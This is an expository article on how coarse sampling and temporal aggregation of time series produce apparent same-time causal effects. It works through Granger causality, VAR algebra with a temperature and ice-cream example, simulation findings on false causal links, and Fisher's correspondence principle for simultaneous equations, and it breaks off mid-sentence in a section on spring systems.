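# Apparent instantaneous causation in coarse or incomplete data

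## Causes, lags and measurement intervals

In apparent instantaneous causation, one variable seems to affect another within a single measurement interval. This arises wherever measurement is slower than the process under study, which is common in economics and neuroscience.

Ice cream sales are a clear example. According to *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Temporally Aggregated I.I.D. Data* (Fan, Gong and Zhang, 2024), heat at a particular moment makes someone decide to buy, and the sale follows a little later. But the data usually contain only one average temperature and one sales total per day. A hot spell at 2:00 and the purchase it prompts at 2:10 are recorded in the same row, so temperature seems to affect sales instantly. If heat takes ten minutes to produce a sale, a daily figure combines 144 such steps. Actual records can be much coarser. One American series has 30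 readings of average temperature and ice cream consumption per head, each covering four weeks, or 4,032 ten-minute steps. R Documentation's *Ice Cream Consumption* traces the series to a 1960 bulletin by Hildreth and Lu.

### Equations that predict and equations that describe interventions

A time series is a sequence of readings of one variable at successive times. The lag of an effect is the number of time steps between the cause and the effect. When several series influence one another, the standard simple model is the vector autoregression (VAR), in which each variable is a weighted sum of past values of all the variables, plus noise. With a single lag it is a VAR(1):

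$$\mathbf{x}_t = A\,\mathbf{x}_{t-1} + \mathbf{e}_t$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ lists the values of all variables at time $t$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the matrix $A$ is the weight of variable $j$'s previous value in variable $i$'s present value. The noise $\mathbf{e}_t$ represents all influences on the variables at time $t$ that could not be predicted from the variables' past.

Take two variables, and think of $x$ as temperature and $y$ as ice cream sales, each measured as a departure from its normal level:

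$$x_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + e_{1,t}$$
$$y_t = 0.8\,x_{t-1} + e_{2,t}$$

The two noise terms each have variance 1 and are independent of each other and over time. Half of the warmth carries over to the next step, and warmth raises sales one step later. The second column of $A$ is all zeros because sales ($y$) affect neither later warmth nor later sales.

Such equations can be read in two ways. As a prediction equation, the second line gives the best forecast of $y_t$ from the past, and 0.8 is the weight that makes the forecast errors smallest. As a structural equation, it gives the result of an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside the system. Raising $x_{t-1}$ by one unit raises $y_t$ by 0.8. It also raises $x_t$ by 0.5, which in turn raises $y_{t+1}$ by 0.4. Setting $y$ leaves $x$ unchanged. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Thing Leads to Another*,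 a tutorial on causal discovery from time series, that the intervention need only be possible in principle. A structural equation can therefore describe the effects of the weather even if nobody can change it.

The two readings agree for this system, but they often differ. Yuan and Shou's *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* describes a driver that reaches one variable after one step and another after two. If only the two driven variables are observed, the early one forecasts the late one, and a fitted VAR will give it a nonzero weight. Yet forcing the early variable up or down would not change the late one. The driver here is a latent variable, meaning that it acts in the system but is absent from the data. Fitting a VAR by least squares gives prediction equations, and interpreting them as structural equations requires further assumptions. The most common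 is that no latent variable acts on two or more of the observed ones.

### Causal graphs over time

A causal graph represents structural equations with arrows. In the full graph, every variable has a node for each time step, and a directed edge runs from each direct cause to its effect. The two-variable system above has the edges $x_{t-1} \to x_t$ and $x_{t-1} \to y_t$ for all $t$, so a window of two steps is enough to show the pattern.

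A summary graph has only one node for each variable. In *CausalCompass* (2026), a study of how causal discovery methods perform when their assumptions fail, an edge runs from one variable to a different one if there is an effect at any lag, including zero, and from a variable to itself only if there is an effect at a lag of at least one. The example reduces to $x \to y$ with a loop on $x$. The summary graph doesn't show lags, so an effect that takes one step looks the same as an effect within the same step. Summary graphs can also contain cycles where the full graph has none. If $x$ affects $y$ one step later and $y$ affects $x$ one step after that, the summary graph has arrows both ways, although every arrow in the full graph points forward in time. When a latent variable affects two observed ones, a bidirected edge, $x \leftrightarrow y$, can indicate this without showing the latent variable.

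Conditional independence connects these graphs to data. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither gives any further information about the other. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (Hasan, Hossain and Gani, 2023) describes the patterns from which larger graphs are built. In a chain, $a \to b \to c$, the ends are dependent but become independent given the middle. The same holds in a fork, $a \leftarrow b \to c$, where $b$ is a common cause. In a collider, $a \to b \leftarrow c$, the two causes are independent but become dependent given their common effect.

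In the example, $x_t$ and $y_t$ both depend on $x_{t-1}$. This fork makes them correlated even though neither affects the other within the step. The variance of $x$ settles at $1/(1-0.25) = 4/3$, so the covariance of $x_t$ and $y_t$ is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 4/3 \approx 0.53$ and their correlation is about 0.34. Given $x_{t-1}$, they are independent, because only $e_{1,t}$ and $e_{2,t}$ still vary. An analyst whose records lack $x_{t-1}$ cannot condition on it to remove the correlation.

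### Granger causality and instantaneous causality

The economist Clive Granger proposed a definition of causality that requires no intervention and no graph, only forecasts. In Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, the starting point is $U$, all the information in the universe up to the previous step. Write $\sigma^2(y \mid U)$ for the error variance of the best forecast of $y_t$ from $U$, and $U - x$ for the same information without the history of $x$. Then $x$ causes $y$ if

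$$\sigma^2(y \mid U) < \sigma^2(y \mid U - x).$$

If $y$ also causes $x$ in this sense, there is feedback. Granger also defined a causality lag, which is roughly how many steps back one must go before readings of the cause help predict the effect.

Granger conceded that requiring all the information in the universe was the "one completely unreal aspect" of the definitions. The working version replaces $U$ with a chosen set of series and uses only linear forecasts. Granger causality therefore always depends on which series are in the set, and omitting a series can make causality appear where there is none. Chamberlain (1982), in *The General Equivalence of Granger and Sims Causality*, later dropped the restriction to linear forecasts and defined the absence of causality as conditional independence, meaning that $x$ does not cause $y$ if $y_t$ is independent of past $x$ given past $y$.

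In the two-variable system, a forecast of $y_t$ from the past of $y$ alone has an error variance of about 1.75. Adding the past of $x$ reduces it to 1, the variance of $e_{2,t}$, so $x$ Granger-causes $y$. The error variance for $x_t$ is 1 with or without the past of $y$, so $y$ does not Granger-cause $x$. The test finds the correct direction of causation because the sampling interval matches the time step of the process and no data are missing.

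Instantaneous causality was a separate definition in the same article. It holds from $x$ to $y$ if the present value of $x$ improves the forecast of the present value of $y$, over and above everything already known from the past:

$$\sigma^2(y \mid U, x_t) < \sigma^2(y \mid U).$$

"Forecast" is used loosely here, and Granger put "predicted" in quotation marks. In a VAR, there is no instantaneous causality between two variables exactly when their noise terms are uncorrelated. *A Nonparametric Test for Instantaneous Causality with Time-Varying Variances* (Wu, Wu and Xiao, 2025) bases its test on this condition.

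Despite its name, instantaneous causality has no direction. Dufour (1982), in *Causalité dans les modèles de séries chronologiques multivariés*, states as a theorem that $x$ causes $y$ instantaneously if and only if $y$ causes $x$ instantaneously. In a VAR with two variables, let $u_x$ and $u_y$ be the parts of $x_t$ and $y_t$ that the past does not predict, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. Knowing $u_x$ reduces the error variance for $y_t$ to a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of what it was, and knowing $u_y$ does the same for $x_t$. So either both predictions improve, in equal proportion, or neither does. In Dufour's notation, a plain line without an arrowhead joins two series that have only instantaneous causality.

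The same correlation between $u_x$ and $u_y$ can arise from causation in either direction or from a common cause. Suppose each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. One can write $u_y = 0.5\,u_x + v$, with $v$ independent of $u_x$ and of variance 0.75, and read it as $x_t \to y_t$. One can also write $u_x = 0.5\,u_y + w$, with $w$ independent of $u_y$ and of variance 0.75, and read it as $y_t \to x_t$. Or $u_x$ and $u_y$ may each be the sum of a shared latent variable of variance 0.5 and independent noise of variance 0.5, with no causation between them. All three models give the same variances and covariances, but they differ in the effects of interventions. Raising $x_t$ by one unit raises $y_t$ by 0.5 under $x_t \to y_t$ and leaves it unchanged under the other two. Granger noted that, without prior knowledge of some coefficients, one can always arrange the same-time terms of such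 a model into a one-way sequence, which gives it a "spurious causal-chain appearance".

### Readings and totals

Granger suspected that much of the apparent instantaneous causality in economics was an artifact of infrequent recording or a missing variable. A model of quarterly figures might need same-time terms that a model of monthly figures for the same economy would not. Butler and colleagues likewise wrote in 2026 that instantaneous causation is often a sign of too low a sampling rate.

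The causal time scale is the step at which the modelled causes act. Data with one value for every $k$ of these steps can come from subsampling or temporal aggregation, which lose different information. Subsampling keeps one observation in every $k$ and discards the rest, so the recorded series is $X_T = x_{kT}$. Temporal aggregation replaces each block of $k$ observations with its sum or average. For a process that changes daily, Yuan and Shou contrast weekly measurements (subsampling) with weekly averages (aggregation).

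Which of these applies depends mostly on the kind of variable. Economists distinguish stock variables, which have a value at a moment, from flow variables, which accumulate over a period. The money in a bank account is a stock and the owner's income is a flow. Breitung and Swanson (2001), in *Temporal Aggregation and Causality in Multiple Time Series Models*, subsample stocks and add up flows. They divide the sum by $\sqrt{k}$, where others divide by $k$ or not at all. For a fixed $k$ this choice changes only the units and not the correlations, but it matters when $k$ grows without limit. Sometimes the treatment depends on how the variable was recorded. Temperature has a value at every moment, like a stock, but the ice cream data record its average, so it is handled like a flow.

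Subsampling discards the readings between recorded moments, including any that would have explained a correlation between the recorded values. Aggregation uses every reading but combines earlier ones with later ones. If heat affects sales one ten-minute step later, 143 of the 144 effects that begin in a day also end in it, so the daily figures include nearly all of the effect but preserve almost no information about its timing.

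### Three views of a same-time effect

One view is that every cause takes time. Granger wrote in 1988, in a passage that Breitung and Swanson quote, that the true causal lag "may be very small but never actually zero". On this view, a same-time effect is an artefact of slow recording or missing variables and should be traced back to the lagged causes behind it. A second view is that the coarse system is a proper object of study, so an arrow from today's average temperature to today's sales is correct if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on daily quantities. This view can draw on the economist Franklin Fisher, who argued in 1970, by Fan and colleagues' account, that simultaneous equations approximate lagged ones as the reaction time shrinks towards zero. Some philosophers defend a third view, that causes coincide in time with their direct effects. Conservation laws give this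 view some initial appeal, since when two quantities have a fixed total, a change in one seems to change the other at once. The disagreement is partly statistical, about how much of the fine-grained order researchers can recover from coarse data and whether they can tell a same-time effect from a latent common cause. It is also about what it would mean to intervene on a daily average, since many different temperature patterns could produce the same one. Finally, people disagree about whether a "previous step" exists when time is continuous, and whether physics permits an influence with no delay.

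## The view that every cause takes time

In *Some Recent Developments in a Concept of Causality* (1988, reprinted by Cambridge University Press in 2001), Granger extended the 1969 diagnosis from many cases of apparent instantaneous causality to all of them. If the true lag is never zero, whatever looks instantaneous can be "explained by either temporal aggregation or missing causal variables", a phrase that Breitung and Swanson quote. They use "temporal aggregation" for both skipping readings and adding them up.

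The position fits Granger's idea of causality, which assumes that the future cannot cause the past. In the 1969 article, Granger saw little use in discussing causality without time, "although philosophers have tried to do so". *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing* (2026) adds the physical reason that any flow of information takes time, since even light takes time to travel. In one of its cases, neural activity is recorded every millisecond, and the effect should appear about eight milliseconds after the cause. If the researchers had grouped the same activity into 20-millisecond bins, cause and effect would have shared a bin more often than not.

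Some methods exclude same-time effects for a more practical reason. *seq2cause* (2026), a method for finding causes in sequences of logged events, models only effects with a positive delay. This is partly because it attributes many identical timestamps to rounding or to systems that write events in batches. It is also because same-time effects can't be identified from a single sequence without further assumptions, though that isn't evidence that they don't exist.

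In a VAR, Granger's position becomes a condition on $\Omega$, the covariance matrix of the noise $\mathbf{e}_t$ at the causal time scale. If every cause takes at least one step and no relevant variable is missing, the noise terms of different variables are uncorrelated, so $\Omega$ is diagonal. Breitung and Swanson adopt this condition and ask how much same-time correlation slow recording alone can create.

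### What skipping readings does

Start from $\mathbf{x}_t = A\mathbf{x}_{t-1} + \mathbf{e}_t$ and replace $\mathbf{x}_{t-1}$ with its own equation:

$$\mathbf{x}_t = A^2\mathbf{x}_{t-2} + \mathbf{e}_t + A\,\mathbf{e}_{t-1}$$

Repeating the substitution until the right-hand side reaches the previous recorded value gives the general form, which Gong, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal Discovery from Temporally Aggregated Time Series*, use as their starting point:

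$$\mathbf{x}_t = A^k\mathbf{x}_{t-k} + \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} A^l\,\mathbf{e}_{t-l}$$

The subsampled series is therefore still a VAR(1), with $A^k$ in place of $A$ and the sum as its new noise. This noise is independent from one record to the next, because each sum uses a different set of shocks. Within a record, however, its components are usually correlated, because a shock to one variable at a skipped step has time to spread to others before the next reading.

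For temperature $x$ and ice cream sales $y$, keeping every second reading gives

$$x_t = 0.25\,x_{t-2} + (e_{1,t} + 0.5\,e_{1,t-1})$$
$$y_t = 0.4\,x_{t-2} + (e_{2,t} + 0.8\,e_{1,t-1})$$

The lagged weight of temperature in sales has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4. The two noise terms, in parentheses, have variances of 1.25 and 1.64 and a covariance of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so their correlation has risen from zero to $0.4/\sqrt{1.25 \times 1.64} \approx 0.28$.

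All of this correlation comes from $e_{1,t-1}$, the change in warmth at the skipped reading, which affects both recorded values as a latent common cause would. An analyst who interpreted the correlation as a causal arrow from $x_t$ to $y_t$ would estimate that one extra unit of warmth immediately raises sales by 0.32. The true same-time effect is zero, since setting $x_t$ does not change $y_t$.

Suppose instead that temperature has no memory, so that $x_t = e_{1,t}$. The shock at the skipped step still affects sales but does not affect the next recorded temperature. Now $A^2 = 0$ and the noise terms are uncorrelated. Temperature accounts for 39% of the variance of sales, yet the recorded series are unrelated at every lag. This qualifies a remark in the 1969 article, where Granger wrote that a cause with a lag of one unit will look instantaneous if the series are sampled every two units. That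 happens only if some earlier shock affects both recorded values, so in a one-way system the cause must have some memory.

Skipping readings can also replace a lagged effect with an apparent same-time one. In a system adapted from *Identifiability and Estimation of Structural Vector Autoregressive Models* (2017), the first variable's new value includes 0.8 times its own previous value and 0.5 times the second variable's, while the second variable's new value includes $-0.8$ times its own previous value. Over two steps, the second variable can affect the first by two routes, with weights of $0.8 \times 0.5$ and $0.5 \times (-0.8)$, which cancel. With every second reading missing, the lagged effect therefore vanishes, and the noise terms have a same-time correlation of about $-0.23$, although the original system's noise had none.

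### What averaging does

For averages, add up the VAR over all $k$ steps of a block. Let $\mathbf{S}$ be the sum of the readings in the block and $\mathbf{E}$ the sum of the noise. The right-hand side contains the sum of the *previous* readings, which is nearly the same as $\mathbf{S}$. It includes the last reading of the preceding block, $\mathbf{x}_{\text{before}}$, and lacks the last reading of the current one, $\mathbf{x}_{\text{end}}$:

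$$\mathbf{S} = A\,(\mathbf{S} + \mathbf{x}_{\text{before}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{end}}) + \mathbf{E}$$

Now divide by $\sqrt{k}$, as Breitung and Swanson do. The noise term $\bar{\mathbf{E}} = \mathbf{E}/\sqrt{k}$ has covariance $\Omega$ however long the block is. The two readings at the edges do not grow with the block, so after the division they shrink towards zero. For large $k$, this leaves

$$\bar{\mathbf{X}} \approx A\bar{\mathbf{X}} + \bar{\mathbf{E}}, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\bar{\mathbf{X}}) \to (I-A)^{-1}\,\Omega\,(I-A')^{-1}$$

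where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A'$ is $A$ with its rows and columns exchanged. The matrix that used to connect one step with the next now connects variables within the same record. Lagged dependence dies out because neighbouring blocks influence each other mainly through the readings near their common edge, which make up a smaller and smaller share of the total.

In the example, the limiting equations are $\bar X = 0.5\bar X + \bar E_1$, which simplifies to $\bar X = 2\bar E_1$, and $\bar Y = 0.8\bar X + \bar E_2$. The variances of $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$ are 4 and 3.56 and their covariance is 3.2, so the correlation is about 0.85. The original weight of 0.8 is now a same-time weight, and the noise in sales is independent of temperature. Heavy averaging therefore approaches a model with a same-time arrow from temperature to sales, whereas skipping readings leaves no arrow between them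 but gives their noise terms a shared hidden source. The difference is clearest when temperature does not depend on its own past. Skipping every second reading then removes the connection altogether, but long averages of the same process have a correlation of about 0.62.

If each step's sales also included a share $c$ of the previous step's sales, the same-time weight would be $0.8/(1-c)$, which is the total effect of a unit of warmth on sales over all later steps. If sales also affected temperature, the limiting model would have same-time arrows in both directions.

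*Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026), a study of directional structure in time series, includes a theorem that the covariance within a record is the same at every sampling rate for readings taken at single moments, but not for sums. In the example, the plain correlation between recorded temperature and recorded sales is 0.34 however many readings are skipped. As lagged dependence disappears, the correlation of the noise rises and levels off at 0.34.

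The table shows how the example changes as the length of each record increases from one step to 144 steps (a full day). The last column is the weight that a VAR(1) fitted to unlimited data would give to the previous block's sales when predicting temperature.

| Steps per record ($k$) | Skipping: weight of previous recorded $x$ in $y$ | Skipping: correlation of noise terms | Averaging: correlation of $x$ and $y$ in the same record | Averaging: weight of previous $y$ in $x$ |
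|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.56 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.71 | −0.13 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 144 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.84 | −0.01 |

With 144 steps, the correlation between one day's temperature and the next day's sales is below 0.01.

The last column should contain only zeros, because sales never affect the weather. The false weight arises because an average doesn't show when in the block the warmth occurred. If two blocks have the same average temperature, the one with higher sales probably had its warmth earlier, since early warmth has time to produce sales before the block ends. Early warmth has also faded more by the start of the next block, so high sales predict a slightly cooler next block, and the VAR gives them a negative weight. In the algebra of Gong and colleagues, the lagged matrix for averages is again $A^k$,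 but the noise in each block shares some shocks with the noise in the previous block, and an ordinary VAR does not model this overlap.

### False links among three or more series

With more than two series, aggregation might produce a same-time link between two variables that have no causal connection at the fine scale. Breitung and Swanson call this spurious instantaneous causality and look for conditions that rule it out. They measure such links by partial correlation, which is the correlation left between two variables after subtracting from each the part that a linear formula can predict from the other variables.

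Their first proposition covers stationary series, which fluctuate around a fixed level. As $k$ grows, subsampled stocks lose all dependence between records and keep their original same-time covariance. Aggregated flows tend to the covariance matrix derived above. The covariance between neighbouring blocks shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, and the covariance between more distant blocks shrinks faster. The second proposition covers series such as random walks, which have no fixed level to return to, so only their changes are stationary. The same long-run matrix governs the changes in the aggregated data, for both stocks and flows. For flows, averaging also makes successive changes correlated. Working found in 1960 that this correlation is 0.25 for a random walk.

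The third proposition gives conditions that rule out a false link. Suppose the fine-scale noise terms are uncorrelated, $x$ and $y$ do not cause each other, and at least one of the two causes none of the remaining variables. Then the partial correlation of $X$ and $Y$, given the remaining variables, tends to zero. This holds for stationary flows and for wandering series, whether stocks or flows, but not for stationary stocks. For example, if $x$ affects $y$ and $y$ affects $z$ in a chain, long averages of $x$ and $z$ are uncorrelated given the average of $y$. An analyst could then correctly conclude that $x$ has no direct effect on $z$.

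Three details in the 2001 draft need correcting. The published version appeared in 2002 as *Temporal aggregation and spurious instantaneous causality in multiple time series models*. In the draft's Example B, two unrelated flows $y$ and $z$ both affect $x$ one step later, with weights $a$ and $b$, and all noise terms have variance 1. The draft gives the limiting partial correlation of $Y$ and $Z$ given $X$ as $-ab/(a^2+b^2+1)$. That is the conditional covariance. Dividing by the conditional standard deviations gives the partial correlation:

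$$\rho(Y, Z \mid X) = \frac{-ab}{\sqrt{(1+a^2)(1+b^2)}}$$

For $a = b = 1$, the correct value is $-1/2$ and the printed one is $-1/3$. The draft's conclusion that the link vanishes only if $a$ or $b$ is zero still holds. The link comes from conditioning on a common effect. At the fine scale, $x_t$ depends on $y_{t-1}$ and $z_{t-1}$, so conditioning on $x_t$ creates no dependence between $y_t$ and $z_t$. Averaging puts the effect in the same record as its two causes, which makes it a collider within that record.

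Example B also contradicts the draft's Corollary 1, according to which no false link can arise without feedback among the variables. The example has no feedback but still produces a false link. Such a link depends instead on whether the two variables have a direct effect in common.

Example C is meant to show why the third proposition fails for stationary stocks, but its equation is wrong. In the example, $x$ affects $y$ and $y$ affects $z$, no variable has memory, and only every third reading or fewer is kept. The draft gives $Z_T = ab\,X_T$ plus noise. But $z_t$ depends on $x_{t-2}$, which is not recorded and is independent of $x_t$, so the three recorded series are unrelated, as the draft's Proposition 1(i) implies. The general point still holds if the cause has memory. Adding a third variable, $z_t = 0.8\,y_{t-1} + e_{3,t}$, to the temperature and sales example gives $x_t$ and $z_t$ a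 partial correlation of about 0.07 given $y_t$, and skipping more readings does not remove it.

These propositions describe the limit of very long intervals. To see how long the intervals must be for the propositions to be useful, Breitung and Swanson simulated the same chain with weights of 0.5 between variables and gave each variable a persistence $a$, the share of its value that carries over to the next step. They aggregated the data to 100 records, fitted a VAR with four lags, and tested whether the noise terms of $x$ and $z$ were uncorrelated given that of $y$. They ran 10,000 simulations for each setting up to $k = 100$ and 2,000 for $k = 200$ and $k = 500$. Since the link between $x$ and $z$ is absent in the limit, a test at the 5% level should find it in about 5% of samples.

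For stationary flows without persistence, the test found a false link in 10% of samples at $k = 2$ and in 7% from $k = 5$ onwards. With a persistence of 0.6, the rate rose to 35% at $k = 10$ and fell back to 9% at $k = 50$. With a persistence of 0.8, it was 61% at $k = 5$ and 98% at $k = 20$, then fell slowly to 47% at $k = 100$, 22% at $k = 200$ and 11% at $k = 500$. The text describes the rates as converging to 5%, though most level off at 7%.

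Breitung and Swanson conclude that their results hold even for short intervals if the series are not very persistent, which is a serious restriction. A day has 144 ten-minute steps, which is between $k = 100$ and $k = 200$, where a persistence of 0.8 still produces far too many false links. Air temperature usually changes little in ten minutes, so its persistence is probably above 0.8.

### Which intervals mislead most

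The simulations suggest that errors can get worse before they get better as the interval grows. Rajaguru and Abeysinghe (2012), in *The distortionary effects of temporal aggregation on Granger causality*, studied this pattern for two series by calculating what a VAR(1) would estimate from sums over 3, 12 and 60 steps, which correspond to quarterly, annual and five-year data if a step is a month. They conclude that inferences about causality are most distorted when the interval is just longer than the true causal lag. At much longer intervals, lagged effects mostly disappear and only same-time correlation is left.

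Rajaguru and Abeysinghe used simulations to measure how often a researcher would find feedback that does not exist. They simulated 480 steps in which one variable affected the other, with no effect in return. When the persistence of the cause and the size of its effect were both 0.9, a standard test at the 5% level found a reverse effect in 81% of samples with three-step blocks and in 47% with twelve-step blocks. When both were 0.5, the rates were 12% and 5%. Longer blocks leave fewer records, which by itself makes any effect harder to detect, but they report the same basic findings from some simulations with a fixed 160 records. If the cause has no persistence, no false feedback arises at any block length.

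The rule about blocks just longer than the lag works best for causes with low persistence. For a cause with a persistence of 0.95 and an effect of 0.8, the calculated false weight is $-0.20$ with three-step blocks, $-0.80$ with twelve and $-1.24$ with sixty. Breitung and Swanson likewise found false links most often at $k = 20$ when persistence was 0.8, although each effect in their chain took a single step. The worst interval seems to depend on how long the cause's fluctuations last as well as on the lag.

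Aggregation can also hide real causation. In simulations where two variables without persistence affected each other with weights of 0.5, the test detected each effect in 68% of samples with three-step blocks but in only 6% with twelve-step blocks, which is about the rate expected by chance. Same-time correlation may not reveal the connection either, since it is zero at every block length when one weight is 0.5 and the other is $-0.5$. *Temporal Aggregation, Causality Distortions, and a Sign Rule* (Rajaguru and Abeysinghe, 2003) gives Singapore's exchange-rate policy as a possible real case. Higher imported inflation leads the monetary authority to let the currency rise, which lowers inflation, yet the observed data hardly show the relationship.

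Their own test on real data also comes from Singapore, where people must bid for a certificate before buying a car. Monthly data from August 1990 to April 1999 indicated that share prices affected the price of certificates for luxury cars, but not the reverse. When Rajaguru and Abeysinghe averaged the data over four or six months, an apparent effect of certificate prices on share prices became significant at the 10% level. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the six-month data have only 16 records and the reverse effect was not significant with five-month averages. The same-time correlation of the noise also stayed close to zero, so the case illustrates false feedback better than apparent instantaneous causation. Rajaguru and Abeysinghe expected this, because both series wander and share a stable long-run relation, which keeps lagged effects from vanishing.

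These findings complicate Granger's 1969 suggestion that more frequent recording would make much apparent instantaneous causality disappear. It would if the new interval matched the causal lag, but a shorter interval that is still longer than the lag may make matters worse. In the table above, going from ten steps per record to four lowers the same-time correlation from 0.80 to 0.71 but increases the false weight of sales from $-0.08$ to $-0.13$. Rajaguru and Abeysinghe therefore doubt that moving from annual to quarterly or monthly data helps much, and they recommend annual data for series with a stable long-run relation. Very fine sampling also has drawbacks. According to Butler and colleagues, modest downsampling can make causal effects easier to detect because it smooths out fluctuations that play no part in them.

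Where fine data exist, a researcher can check whether aggregation accounts for what happens in the coarse data. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* does this with simulated systems, using a fitted model to calculate how much directional structure should remain in sums over longer periods. In a fast system, the measure per period falls to 0.63 of its original value when two periods are combined and to 0.014 when ten are. In a slow system, it first rises to 1.19 and then falls to 0.28. The calculated values agreed with the simulations to within sampling error. A direction that disappears from weekly data may therefore still be real if it fades at about the predicted rate.

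### Whether a true same-time effect could remain

All these derivations start from uncorrelated noise at the causal time scale, so they assume that no same-time effects exist there. They prove that slow recording or a missing common cause can produce same-time dependence where there was none, but not that every case arises in one of these ways.

Suppose each day's temperature is independent of the last, has a variance of 4, and affects the same day's sales with a weight of 0.8 and no delay. If the remaining noise in sales has a variance of 1, the variances and covariance are exactly those of the limiting averages above. If the noise is also normally distributed, the two explanations imply the same distribution, and no amount of daily data can distinguish them.

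If the correlation between the noise terms shrank steadily as data were recorded at shorter intervals, such as hourly, that would favour Granger's explanation. If it did not, a defender of the view that every cause takes time could still propose an even shorter lag or another missing variable, and data recorded at intervals cannot rule out every such proposal. In particular cases, knowledge of the process can settle the matter. Rajaguru and Abeysinghe point out that the lag between orders and sales depends on how long production and delivery take, which a researcher can find out without any time series. The statistics do not establish the general claim that no lag is ever zero, which Breitung and Swanson assume.

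## The view that same-time arrows describe a coarse system correctly

Economists were already arguing about same-time effects a generation before Granger. Simultaneous equations, in which variables determine one another within the same period, became a standard tool after Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, put them on a statistical footing. This year's spending might depend on this year's income, for instance, and this year's income on this year's spending. Take the system

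$$x = 0.5\,y + u, \qquad y = 0.4\,x + v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are independent outside influences with variance 1. An ordinary regression of $y$ on $x$ gives a weight of 0.72 instead of 0.4, because $v$ affects $y$, $y$ affects $x$, and so $x$ already contains part of $v$.

The Swedish statistician Herman Wold defended regression. He argued that people respond to what has already happened, so the economy is a causal chain, or recursive system, whose variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. If the noise terms are also independent, regression gives the right weights. Bentzel and Hansen (1953), in *Om simultanitet i ekonomiska modeller*, pointed out that Haavelmo's criticism of regression held only if simultaneity really occurs, which they did not find obvious.

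Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, proposed a compromise in which the weights in simultaneous equations have a causal meaning if a causal chain lies behind them and the equations either approximate that chain or describe its equilibrium. The approximation treats short lags as zero, which Strotz (1960), in *Interdependence As a Specification Error*, classed as a mistake in the form of the model. He also asked how much this mistake matters for estimation. Equilibrium was the more positive reason for using simultaneous equations, and Wold, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, called it one of the main incentives for moving beyond causal chains. Another paper in the same volume replied to the argument from time that, even if causes always come first, averages over periods much longer than the causal lag need not have any causal order.

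### Fisher's correspondence

Franklin Fisher worked out when the compromise holds for averages, which are more common in economics than readings at single moments. Fisher (1967), in *A Correspondence Principle for Simultaneous Equation Models*, a working paper that appeared in *Econometrica* in 1970, divides each observation interval into $k$ short steps and assumes that the outside influences $\mathbf{b}$ stay constant throughout:

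$$\mathbf{y}_s = A\,\mathbf{y}_{s-1} + \mathbf{b}, \qquad s = 1, \dots, k$$

As with the averaged VAR, $A$ then connects the averages within one interval, except for an edge term, which here is $A(\mathbf{y}_0 - \mathbf{y}_k)/k$. If this term vanishes as the steps become shorter and more numerous, the averages satisfy the simultaneous equations $\bar{\mathbf{y}} = A\bar{\mathbf{y}} + \mathbf{b}$, which have the same weights as the lagged system.

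In the two-variable system, let $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, and suppose each step sets $x$ to $0.5y + u$ and $y$ to $0.4x + v$, using the values from the step before. Starting from zero, the pair $(x, y)$ goes to (1, 0), (1, 0.4), (1.2, 0.4), (1.2, 0.48), (1.24, 0.48) and so on. It settles at $x = 1.25$ and $y = 0.5$, the solution of the simultaneous equations. The averages over 144 steps are about 1.246 and 0.495, so the starting values have little effect on them.

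To predict an intervention on $x$ in the settled system, one replaces the equation for $x$ and keeps the equation for $y$. Holding $x$ at 2 makes $y$ settle at 0.8, while holding $y$ at 2 makes $x$ settle at 2. By contrast, raising $u$ by one unit leaves both equations in force and raises $x$ by 1.25, of which 0.25 comes back through $y$.

The solution alone does not determine these predictions. The equations $y = 2x - 2$ and $x = 2.5y$ are the same two equations rearranged, so they have the same solution. But keeping the first and setting $x$ to 2 would give $y = 2$. Fisher therefore insisted on a natural form for each equation, with the variable that some decision-maker adjusts on the left. Consumers set consumption, so consumption goes on the left of the consumption equation.

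For linear systems, Fisher's condition is that no eigenvalue of $A$ is larger than 1 in absolute value or equal to 1. The eigenvalues are the factors by which each multiplication by $A$ stretches or shrinks certain combinations of the variables. A value of $-1$ is acceptable because the variables then swing back and forth forever but their average settles. The example has eigenvalues of about $\pm 0.45$, so it meets the condition. With weights of 2 and 0.8 instead of 0.5 and 0.4, the simultaneous equations still have a solution, $x \approx -1.67$ and $y \approx -1.33$, but it doesn't describe the lagged system's behavior, because that system grows without limit in the positive direction.

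The condition must also hold for every smaller system that remains when someone controls one or more variables, because a model can describe the undisturbed averages correctly and still give the wrong result for an intervention. Suppose $x$ takes the value $1.5y - z + 1$, while $y$ and $z$ each copy the previous value of $x$. All three settle at 2, because $z$ restrains the growth that $x$ and $y$ would otherwise cause in each other. If $z$ is then held at 1.9, the simultaneous equations predict that $x$ and $y$ will fall to 1.8, but in the lagged system they rise from 2 without limit.

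Fisher applied this test to a 23-equation version of the Klein-Goldberger model of the American economy. The full model passed, but 34 of about 140 smaller systems failed. All 34 contained the equations for hours worked and for the number of wage and salary workers. This only hinted at a problem with one or both equations, because about 50 other systems containing both passed.

### Equilibria and the direction of arrows

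Physical systems often react faster than anyone measures them, and their equations usually involve rates of change. In *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013) start from such equations and derive a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable. That equation gives the value the variable settles at when its direct causes are held constant, as a function of those causes. Their interventions fix a variable at a constant value from the start onwards. If the system settles at one state from any starting point without the intervention, and at one state, possibly a different one, with it, the structural model predicts both states correctly.

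Their main example is a row of masses joined by springs, with friction. Take two masses between walls 3 units apart, and three identical springs with a natural length of 1. The equilibrium positions satisfy

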